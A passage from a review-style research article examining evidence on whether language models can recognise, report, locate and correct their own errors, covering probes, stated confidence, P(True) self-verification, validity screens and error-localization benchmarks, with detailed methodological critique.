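Lu's result does rule out the more optimistic possibility that the probe and the verdict use separate signals with unrelated noise. If each signal had a d′ of 1.5, the probe would then rank right rejected answers above wrong endorsed ones in 86% of pairs, the same as for answers in general. This figure falls as the noise in the two signals becomes more correlated. It reaches 50% at a correlation of about 0.56, or about 0.37 if both signals have a d′ of 0.8. With a d′ of 1.5, scores as low as Lu's (0.167 to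 0.441) would require correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

When the correctness directions Lu tested transfer between mathematics and films, they tend to make the same mistakes as the model's self-judgement, so they do not provide an independent check on it. This weakens the case for convergent validity, because a probe and a self-judgement that share errors will agree even when both are wrong.

A probe could still be useful alongside the verdict. In the example, the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones in 73% of pairs within the endorsed group, because the yes-or-no verdict discards how far the signal is above the cut-off. An engineer who wants to catch errors that a model endorses should measure AUROC among all endorsed answers, since conflict cases exclude the right ones.

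Lu tested only directions computed by comparing averages, on models with up to 14 billion parameters and on answers with confident verdicts. A more flexible probe, or one trained for a particular task, might find information about correctness that the verdict misses. The 0.693 for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics suggests that such information sometimes exists.

### Errors a model repeats

Same-question comparisons, including Lu's, need questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so they leave out any question on which the model makes the same mistake every time. Those errors may be the most important to detect, since asking the question again won't expose them.

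Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's most probable answer to trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question. They counted an error as self-consistent if the first answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested how well different methods detected self-consistent errors and errors that varied, using equal numbers of each and the same number of right answers. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets.

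| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that varied |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among sampled answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Every method did worse on self-consistent errors. Disagreement among samples could not detect them, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5, since samples disagree for some right answers. Selecting answers by one signal makes that signal look useless or misleading among those answers, as with Lu's conflict cases.

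The probes' scores are more interesting because they stayed well above chance, at 0.75 to 0.86. A probe that detected only how much a model's answers varied could not have scored that high here. However, every comparison was between different questions, so the probe might have detected kinds of question that the model tends to get consistently wrong. Right and wrong answers to the same question can't be compared, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer never gives a right one.

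On the science questions, the number of errors that varied fell sharply as the models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which are the hardest to detect, therefore made up a growing share of the total in those model families. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors in every case, so the first probe had not captured all the available information.

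*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. According to Lu's summary, the paper concludes that correctness and uncertainty about the output can depend on partly distinct features. This fits the finding that probes still work on errors a model repeats without variation. But a feature distinct from uncertainty could still track the model's verdict on its answer, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer and also endorse it.

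## Evidence from stated confidence and self-verification

Asking a model is the most direct way to test whether it can report its errors. Many small models fail this test because they state almost the same high confidence for every answer. Larger and more recent models usually do better, but their results depend heavily on how the researcher asks.

### Ways of asking

| Method | What the model does | What the researcher records |
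|---|---|---|
| Number | States its confidence, usually from 0 to 100 | The number |
| Category | Picks a phrase such as "almost certain" | The phrase's place on an ordered scale |
| P(True) | Judges whether its own answer is true or false | The probability of "True" as the next token |
| Keep or withdraw | Decides whether its answer should stand | The choice |
| Bet | Decides whether to bet that its answer is correct | The choice |

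P(True) is self-verification with a graded result. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, shows a model the question and its answer, and asks for "True" or "False". Phalod then takes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, combines the different spellings of each word, and calculates:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score for True − score for False))

If "True" scores 2 points higher than "False", P(True) is 0.88.

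The methods that ask a model to keep, withdraw or bet on its answers come from research on human memory, where people choose whether to volunteer an answer. The results depend on the model's decision as well as its judgement, since it could doubt an answer and still keep it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence and confidence based on token probabilities do not measure the same thing, so researchers have to test whether the methods agree.

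### Cacioli's validity screen

Some personality tests include scales that detect people who answer "true" to everything. Clinicians check these scales first because such a pattern makes the other scores meaningless. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, applied a similar screen to language models. Cacioli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis, then had seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answer 524 trivia questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100.

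The screen counts a confidence of 50 or more as high and calculates three indices, which take their names from clinical scales:

- L is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence.
- Fp is the share of right answers given with low confidence.
- RBS is Fp − (1 − L). It is positive when low confidence is more common on right answers than on wrong ones.

The checks run in this order:

1. The model fails if it uses fewer than three confidence values, or if more than 95% of its ratings fall on the same side of 50.
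2. The screen gives no verdict if any combination of high or low confidence with a right or wrong answer has fewer than five cases.
3. The model fails if Fp is at least 0.50 and the lower end of its 95% interval is above 0.40.
4. The model fails if L is at least 0.95 and the lower end of its interval is above 0.90.
5. The model fails if RBS is above 0.05 and its interval excludes zero.

A model that crosses a threshold without meeting the condition on the interval is "Indeterminate".

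All seven models failed the first check. On average, 91.7% of their ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50. Yet AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly more often than chance.

### Why an AUROC above chance may not help

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. It states a confidence of 100 for 680 of the right answers and 240 of the wrong ones, and a confidence of 80 for the other 20 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The AUROC of these ratings is 0.586. Withholding the 80 less confident answers raises accuracy from 70% to 73.9%. The other 920 answers all have the same rating, so no cut-off can raise accuracy further, even for a user who wants 90%.

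A rare warning can still be useful, so Cacioli goes too far in concluding that a system "cannot act on a signal identical for 97% of inputs". In the example, 60 of the 80 less confident answers are wrong. But the warning misses 80% of the errors, and an AUROC of 0.527 would indicate a much weaker signal than the one in the example. With only two confidence values, that AUROC would mean low ratings were just 5 percentage points more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

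The failures are weaker evidence than the 91.7% because they depend on the cut-off of 50. A model that stated 100 for every right answer and 60 for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC and still fail the first check. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (November 2026) tested a revised screen on other stated-confidence data. Most models failed with a cut-off of 50, but most passed with a cut-off between 90 and 95.

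Cacioli also tried ten confidence categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, probably because the prompt included an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" without explanation, but no instruction to answer the question. We can therefore learn little about categories from this experiment.

Average token log-probability explained almost none of the variation in stated confidence. This is weak evidence that the two measures differ, because the ratings hardly varied. Confidence averaged across the seven models did correlate with question difficulty, at 0.50. Cacioli takes this as a sign that the models have information that is mostly missing from their ratings. That information could be only about which questions are hard, and not about whether a particular answer is wrong.

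### The test against selective prediction

Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested whether the screen's verdicts predict performance on a practical task, selective prediction, where a system gives only the answers with the highest confidence. In this pre-registered study, 20 larger models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. The 14 models that passed the screen had an average AUROC of 0.624, compared with 0.357 for the three that failed. Cacioli cites this gap of 2.81 standard deviations as evidence that the screen works.

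Cacioli has since withdrawn this as a validation. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 times, but the software recorded each refusal as an answer the model kept and bet on, then scored it as an error. This made the model look confident in its mistakes and gave it an AUROC of 0.031. The other failing models averaged 0.520.

The test was also partly circular, because the screen and the outcome used the same keep-or-withdraw choices on the same questions. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC equals (1 − RBS)/2, so a model that fails the screen because its RBS is positive must have an AUROC below 0.5. Adding the bets to the outcome doesn't make the outcome independent of the screen. The screen has not yet passed a test on new data.

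Under the revised version, a model passes only if its confidence measurably tracks correctness. Under the previous rules, a simulated model that kept a random 80% of its answers passed about half the time. Of the 20 real models, 15 now pass, four are indeterminate, and one, DeepSeek-R1, fails because it withdrew 95% of its right answers. Only six of the 20 verdicts reproduce reliably when the test uses only half the questions.

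Accurate models are especially hard to assess because they make so few errors. To show that a model is confident in nearly all its errors, the screen needs at least 35 errors if the model keeps every wrong answer, and 139 if it keeps 95% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which suggests this pattern, but 24 errors are too few to establish it. As models improve, tests of whether they recognise their errors will need more questions or harder ones.

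### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

The keep-or-withdraw data come from the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, in which Cacioli gave the 20 models 524 questions across six tasks. The main measure is:

withdrawal difference = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

This is RBS with the sign reversed. A model that withdrew 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones would score 70 percentage points, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85.

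Cacioli describes three profiles:

- Blanket confidence: five models kept at least 95% of their answers.
- Blanket withdrawal: DeepSeek-R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on each of the five main tasks.
- Selective sensitivity: eight models had an average withdrawal difference of at least 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 39.4.

The other six models fit none of these profiles consistently. Cacioli says the cut-offs sit at a "stability plateau", but moving them by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models. High accuracy can also look like blanket confidence, because a model that got 96% of questions right and withdrew exactly its wrong answers would still keep 96% of its answers. Two of the five models classed as showing blanket confidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, now pass the revised screen, so their choices track correctness to some extent.

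Cacioli suggests that blanket confidence is consistent with monitoring without control, in Nelson and Narens's sense. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, because a model that never noticed an error would also keep every answer. Withdrawal is ambiguous too. For 37% of its right answers, DeepSeek-R1 chose both to withdraw the answer and to bet on it, so it can't have been using "withdraw" simply to mean "this is wrong".

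A more general objection is that these choices are learned policies, not introspective reports. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, accepts that they are policies but replies that the screen only tests whether they carry information about correctness. Such information is enough to support the claim that errors are reportable, but not the claim that the model has privileged access to them.

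The battery's reliability is modest. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently models that score higher on one task also score higher on the others, was 0.54. The correlation between two halves of the battery was 0.51, or 0.68 after correction for the shorter length. Cacioli argues that a low alpha is expected because monitoring may differ between subjects, but random error would also lower it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal difference ranged from 8.3 points on one task to 93.0 on another. It answered 86 of the 88 questions in the second task correctly, so the 93.0 is based on only two errors, both of which it withdrew.

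The alpha and split-half figures also include the sixth task, where the scoring was faulty. Of the 168 answers marked wrong on that task, 83 were right but written in a different notation from the answer key.

### The claim of convergence

Cacioli claims that the battery's results converge with those of the earlier study of token log-probabilities in four smaller models. In both, the models' accuracy ranking was supposedly close to the reverse of their self-monitoring ranking. Cacioli cites Campbell and Fiske in support.

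But Campbell and Fiske's test requires scoring the same cases by different methods. These two studies tested different models on different questions, so no model or answer has a score from both. At best, their results show a similar pattern, which could arise even if the two measures ranked the same models in unrelated ways.

The inverted ranking has not held up. Cacioli dropped the claim after correcting the earlier study's labels. In the battery, the correlation between accuracy and the average withdrawal difference across models was +0.16, whereas an inverted ranking would give a negative correlation.

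Cacioli compared the battery with stated confidence on the same 20 models and found a rank correlation of 0.00. The two measures disagreed in both directions. DeepSeek-R1 failed the screen on its keep-or-withdraw choices, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.769 on multiple-choice exam questions. Three Gemma 3 models passed the screen, but their stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.498 to 0.565.

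### The 47-point gap in the Metacognitive Probe

*The Metacognitive Probe* also reports a large difference between two measures, but within one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of eight models on one calibration task (88 out of 100) and lowest on another (41). The author, Rafael Oliveira, calls this a 47-point dissociation.

The two scores have different scales, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. The first task has 24 questions and asks for confidence from 1 to 10. Its score is (r + 1)/2 × 100, where r is the correlation between confidence and correctness, so a score of 50 means no correlation. The second task has 12 factual questions and asks for confidence from 0 to 100. Its score is 100 × (1 − Brier score), minus up to 30 points if the ratings vary too little.

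Most of the gap also comes from the scoring. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated a confidence of 100 on 11 of the 12 questions and 95 on the other. Oliveira's program marked eight answers right. Under the published formula, that gives about 67 points before penalties, although the paper reports 60. The penalties lower the score from 67 to 41. Oliveira set the penalty thresholds after seeing the eight models' answers, and the gap ranges from 30 to 56 points under nine alternative pairs of thresholds.

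Two of the four answers marked wrong were right. The model wrote "Robert B. Laughlin" where the answer key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" where the key had "Hastings Ismay". Counting both as right would raise the score before penalties to about 83, only five points below the 88 on the first task.

Oliveira set a reliability standard for agreement among 69 people who answered a sample of the questions, and none of the five tasks fully met it. The first calibration task had an alpha of 0.02 and the second 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement. Agreement among people is weak evidence of how reliably the tasks measure models, but the small number of questions is a serious problem because it makes the estimates imprecise. On the first task, the rank correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence and its correctness was 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.80.

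The model still gave maximum confidence to its two real errors on the second task. A system that sent only low-confidence answers to a person would not have sent either one. This does not show that the model monitors itself well on one kind of question and badly on another, because the confidence scale also changed, which can affect the results by itself.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

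Self-verification sometimes works much better than token probabilities. Phalod tested P(True) on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Phalod compared P(True) with the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, either averaged or summed, and always computed P(True) for the option with the highest average log-probability.

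| Model | Dataset | AUROC, average log-probability | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ARC-Challenge | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | ARC-Challenge | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
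| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

The gain from P(True) for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge is large enough to matter in practice. At a 10% error rate, the model could answer 46% of the questions using P(True), compared with 33% using the total log-probability and under 1% using the average log-probability.

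Part of this success may come from the way Phalod chose the answers. Phalod took the option with the highest average log-probability instead of having the models write an answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, that option was right on 60.2% of ARC-Challenge questions. The model might have chosen a different option if asked directly, and rejecting an option it would never have given is easier than recognising its own mistake.

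On TruthfulQA, the total log-probability outperformed P(True) for all five models. TinyLlama's P(True) score of 0.363 means it usually gave wrong answers a higher P(True) than right ones, plausibly because a model that has learned a misconception will also endorse it when checking. Phalod cautions that the two datasets differ in too many ways to establish this explanation.

Changing the prompt to ask Qwen2.5-1.5B to audit the TruthfulQA answer raised its AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. The same change made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B on either dataset.

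*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test of changing the request. Ten open models answered questions in six languages, then judged each answer six times, with the judging instruction in a different language each time. Because the answers stayed the same, any change in P(True) came from the language of the instruction.

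This changed expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 0.04. The change is small compared with the average ECE, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.37 across datasets, but it is purely an effect of the method. On the two datasets with free-text answers, AUROC was higher for nearly every model when the answer was in the same language as the question or the instruction, but calibration did not improve. Researchers who compare models given instructions in different languages could therefore mistake an effect of the language for a difference in self-knowledge.

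Scoring can also distort differences between languages. When Yeom and colleagues scored the chosen option directly on a multiple-choice dataset, accuracy was 19.8 percentage points higher for questions in English than in Hindi. An automatic judge would have reduced that gap to 3.8 points, because the judge marked many wrong answers as correct.

### Bias towards yes and failure to discriminate

Self-judgements are much less reliable on medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models that process both images and text answer medical questions from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong. In 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations, the model accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected right ones.

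A model that accepts 71% of its wrong answers may be unable to tell them from its right ones, or it may be able to tell them apart but accept too many. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also using the rate at which the model accepts its right answers. If that rate is also 71%, d′ is 0 and the model's verdicts carry no information about correctness. If it is 99%, d′ is z(0.99) − z(0.71) = 1.77, which is good discrimination, although the model is more biased towards accepting answers, with a criterion of −1.44 compared with −0.55 in the first case. A stricter cut-off on P(True) would help in the second case but not in the first.

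The overall error rate of 48.5% doesn't show which description fits, because it also depends on how many of the answers were wrong. Jin and colleagues' experiment with swapped images suggests that discrimination was poor. They replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset and asked for the verdict again. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. The swap changed many verdicts, but the models stopped accepting wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones.

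A general tendency to say yes does not fully explain why models accept their own wrong answers. Jin and colleagues also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing each model's errors were to the others, they found that all six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

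A model may judge its wrong answer to be correct because it repeats the same mistake when checking, not because it favours its own answers. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. A model that misreads an image when answering will often misread it the same way when checking.

Jin and colleagues got better results by narrowing the task. They had a model identify one visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances but only 12.1% of the right ones. The models could therefore find some evidence of their errors that they had not used in their original verdicts.

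The 71.0% may not be typical of self-verification. Jin and colleagues found that five of the models accepted wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones. In Cacioli's battery, the eight models with selective sensitivity withdrew wrong answers much more often than right ones.

Bias may be a more stable characteristic of a model than discrimination. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, the share of wrong answers that a model kept had an alpha of 0.92 across the six tasks, compared with 0.54 for the withdrawal difference. Both figures are rough because they include the faulty sixth task. But if the contrast holds, two measures that depend on how readily a model endorses its answers could correlate strongly even if neither reflects much knowledge of its errors.

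### Results on more recent models

Larger models do not typically show the ceiling found in the models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In March and April 2026, Cacioli collected stated confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 33 models, 28 passed the revised screen with a cut-off of 90.

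Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus improved from 0.708 in version 4.1 to 0.798 in version 4.5, then stayed about level, at 0.806 in version 4.6 and 0.792 in version 4.7. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649, below the much smaller GPT-oss-20B at 0.793.

A model can also achieve a higher AUROC by making fewer confident errors, without getting better at recognising the errors that remain. Cacioli calls this error removal. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.771, up from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B. It correctly answered 82.6% of the questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. On the questions it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower.

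Cacioli describes the improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 as better monitoring. Of 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with high confidence, Opus 4.5 got 28 right and 52 wrong. But average confidence fell by almost the same amount in both groups, from 85.7 to 77.9 on the 28 and from 89.1 to 81.2 on the 52. On these questions, Opus 4.5 was therefore slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

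That looks more like an improvement in recognizing hard questions than in recognizing its own errors. The AUROCs in this study compare answers to different questions, so they could largely reflect question difficulty. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that a model's difficulty estimates predict another model's performance about as well as they predict its own.

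## Evidence from changing answers and locating errors

Models can often tell that an answer is wrong when they cannot correct it, or that a solution is wrong when they cannot find the faulty step. They also abandon right answers when a user objects, and sometimes report a problem as solved after calculating that it has no solution. A change of answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model knows about its errors, unless the same study measures whether the model can detect them.

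### Four measures on the same answers

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) collected several of these measures together in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing its most probable token, and rated its confidence by picking one of ten categories. The researchers then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, they showed it its verdict and had it answer the question again.

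The model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. This gives a d′ of 1.67, so it could distinguish the two fairly well, but it had a strong bias towards "yes". Its verdict largely determined whether it changed a wrong answer:

| | Errors the model rejected | Errors the model endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all wrong answers | 32% | 68% |
| Changed at the second attempt | 97% | 27% |
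| Number changed, per 100 wrong answers | 31 | 18 |

The model had just endorsed more than a third of the wrong answers it changed, so changing an answer doesn't always mean that the model had detected an error. Only about a third of the new answers were right, whether or not the model had rejected the original.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second. The published significance test implies that about 310 wrong answers became right and about 40 right ones became wrong, so the model fixed roughly one error in six. Kumaran and colleagues point out that random sampling can't explain the gain, because the model always chose its most probable token. But part of the gain may come from extra reasoning, since the first prompt forbade reasoning while the second did not, and the second answers often included some. Having the model answer again at length, without first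 giving a verdict, would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the verdict.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues interpret these results using two models of confidence from neuroscience. In a first-order model, one signal both selects the answer and determines the confidence in it. For a language model, that signal would be the token probabilities. In a second-order model, a partly separate process evaluates the answer after the language model has produced it, and its result can conflict with the choice. Kumaran and colleagues compare this difference to the one between recall and recognition in human memory, where someone may fail to recall a name but still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong.

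A first-order system by definition chooses the answer it rates highest, but on open-ended questions it could still reasonably reject that answer. Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.3 and seven others 0.1 each. The best answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The argument that a first-order system can't detect its own errors therefore fails for open-ended questions. It holds when there are only two options, since the better one has a probability of at least 0.5.

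The results on wrong answers are better evidence for a second process. Log-probability did not predict which wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence did (0.737). However, log-probability also reflects how predictable the wording is, so it may be a poor measure of the first-order signal.

Stated confidence and log-probability predicted whether the first answer was right about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76, respectively. Stated confidence was clearly better only at predicting the verdict, and some of that advantage could come from response biases that affect both stated confidence and the verdict.

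### The hidden state after the answer

The verification prompt contains the question, the answer and a line break, in that order, followed by the request for a verdict. A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the state at the line break can't depend on that request. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the line-break state to predict what the model would do next.

| What the probe predicts | Probe AUROC | AUROC of the best combination of other measures |
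|---|---|---|
| The verdict, all answers | 0.986 | 0.908 |
| The verdict, wrong answers only | 0.958 | 0.715 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.614 | 0.475 |

They conclude that the model's internal evaluation "contains more information about its own accuracy than it communicates". The figure of 0.986 doesn't support this, because the probe predicted the model's verdict, not whether the answer was right. The probe would be scored as correct if it predicted that the model would endorse a wrong answer. The result does show that the model's verdict is largely settled before anyone asks for it. The probe and the model's self-judgement converge very strongly, but Lu's results on conflict cases suggest that a probe and a self-judgement can agree while both are wrong.

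To test whether the model uses this hidden state, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average from other trials, which cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then used activation patching to restore the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time.

| Restored token | Layer | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
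| Either of two tokens further on | Any | No recovery |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the line break recovered about 74% of the lost d′. Probes could also predict the verdict from the two later tokens, but restoring those had no effect. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

The line break isn't necessary for error detection. Replacing its hidden state with an average lowered d′ only when the researchers also replaced the last token of the answer, which suggests that the two tokens carry overlapping information.

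Patching also doesn't show whether the line break holds an evaluation of the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues believe, or a copy of the answer that later layers evaluate. The recovery peaks at the layers where the probe works best, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

### Why correction needs different knowledge

A model can reject an answer if it knows one fact that rules it out, but to correct the answer it must know the right answer. For example, it might know that the novelist it named died before a prize existed without knowing who won the prize. If Gemma had rejected every wrong answer and kept every right one, but still corrected only a third of the answers it changed, its accuracy would have reached only about 84%.

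The probe's AUROC of 0.614 for successful correction is interesting but weak. With 856 answers, the 95% interval is roughly 0.57 to 0.65. A control that used only word frequencies and text lengths reached 0.585, although that figure may cover a different set of answers. The probe did better with Qwen2.5-7B, reaching 0.774, compared with 0.568 for the other measures.

The probe did better still, scoring 0.813 to 0.858, when Gemma judged wrong answers that GPT-4o had written. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a larger and more varied set of changed answers. Another likely reason is that Gemma could already answer many of these questions correctly, so the probe could succeed by detecting which facts Gemma could recall. They report that the probe still added information after they controlled for how reliably Gemma recalled each fact. But the probe directions for successful correction on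 trivia and on a language-inference task were almost unrelated, so there is no evidence of a general signal that the model can correct an error.

When Li and colleagues used a perfect checker to judge GPT-3.5's answers, one retry guided by a stronger model's notes on similar mistakes raised its average accuracy on nine benchmarks to 76.9%. Accuracy was only 67.3% when GPT-3.5 had three unguided attempts and a question counted as right if any of them succeeded, so the extra knowledge in the notes helped more than further chances to guess.

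Training can improve detection and correction together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models to alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution, and rewarded correct solutions and correct checks. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose by 8.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 11.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Better checking, better solving or both could explain the gain.

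On problems with several steps, models may have more trouble finding errors than correcting them. Tyen and colleagues stated their finding in the title of a 2024 paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. This is compatible with the trivia results. A trivia answer has only one step, so a model told that its answer is wrong learns nothing more from being told where the error is. In a long calculation, a model that knows which step is wrong may only need to redo that step.

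### How error localization works

In the standard task, a model is given a problem and a solution with numbered steps, and must return the number of the first wrong step, or a code such as −1 if there is none. According to *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Tyen and colleagues' BIG-Bench Mistake dataset was the first to make this an explicit test. *ProcessBench* followed with mathematical solutions in which human experts had marked the earliest error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a version of the BIG-Bench Mistake prompt that tells the model not to solve the problem, which discourages it from simply comparing answers.

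Benchmarks usually test only whether a model can find the first error, because later steps are hard to classify. If step 2 is wrong and step 3 follows correctly from it, people can disagree about whether step 3 is an error. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which extends the task to logic and science, scores only the earliest mistake, so this question doesn't arise. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses frontier models' solutions to Olympiad problems, marks every step and counts any step derived from a mistake as wrong. The number of errors in a solution therefore depends on the benchmark.

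*ProcessBench* calculates accuracy separately for solutions with and without errors. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, it then combines the two with a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy with errors × accuracy without errors) / (accuracy with errors + accuracy without errors)

A model that calls every solution correct scores 0 on the first part, so its F1 is 0. One of the two datasets in *FaithSieve* has 130 correct proofs and 70 incorrect ones, so the same model would score 65% on it if the measure were plain accuracy.

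Guessing can be even more effective when errors cluster at one step. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) contains records of AI agents doing scientific tasks. In 68.1% of the 116 records that contain an error, the first error was in the opening step. Always naming that step would therefore score far more than the 7% or so expected from random guessing. The errors cluster there partly because the software is designed so that an agent usually begins by calling a tool.

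The "no error" label is also uncertain. A solution with a correct final answer can contain a faulty step, and language models do not reliably find such steps. In *EngTrace* (2025), an expert reviewed 15 steps that an automatic judge had flagged in correct engineering answers and found that seven were real errors.

### Verdicts and locations for the same proofs

*FaithSieve* allows a direct comparison of detection and localization. Mathematics PhD students checked 550 proofs by GPT-4o and marked the first error in each incorrect one. The errors were natural because the prompt had asked for complete proofs. Six newer models then read each proof and replied with "correct" or a step number. The table shows how often the verdict was right, and how often both the verdict and the location were right.

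| Judge | Olympiad, verdict | Olympiad, verdict and location | University, verdict | University, verdict and location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6% | 57.7% | 75.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 76.5% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |
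| Always "correct" | 43.7% | 43.7% | 65.0% | 65.0% |

On the university proofs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B scored lower on the combined measure than a judge that always answered "correct".

The overall percentages understate the gap between detection and localization, because correct proofs have no error to locate. GPT-5.4 rejected 189 of the 197 incorrect Olympiad proofs (96%), but the published counts imply that it named the right step in only 133 of the 197 (68%). On the university proofs, it rejected 66 of the 70 incorrect proofs and located the error in 42. It named the wrong step in roughly a third of the proofs it correctly rejected.

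Models that gave better verdicts also tended to score higher on the combined measure, but this is poor evidence of convergent validity. A model can score on the combined measure only if its verdict is right, so the two scores would be related even if locating errors were a separate skill. A fairer comparison would use the share of rejected proofs in which the model located the error correctly.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested a system that splits a proof into small inferences and checks some of them in Lean, a formal proof language. With GPT-5.4, it raised the combined score on the Olympiad proofs from 72.3% to 81.4%, a gain of 32 proofs. Nineteen of these were correct proofs that GPT-5.4 had wrongly rejected when judging directly, so only 13 of the 32 came from locating errors better. On a sample of 50 problems, the system used 137 times as many tokens as a direct judgement.

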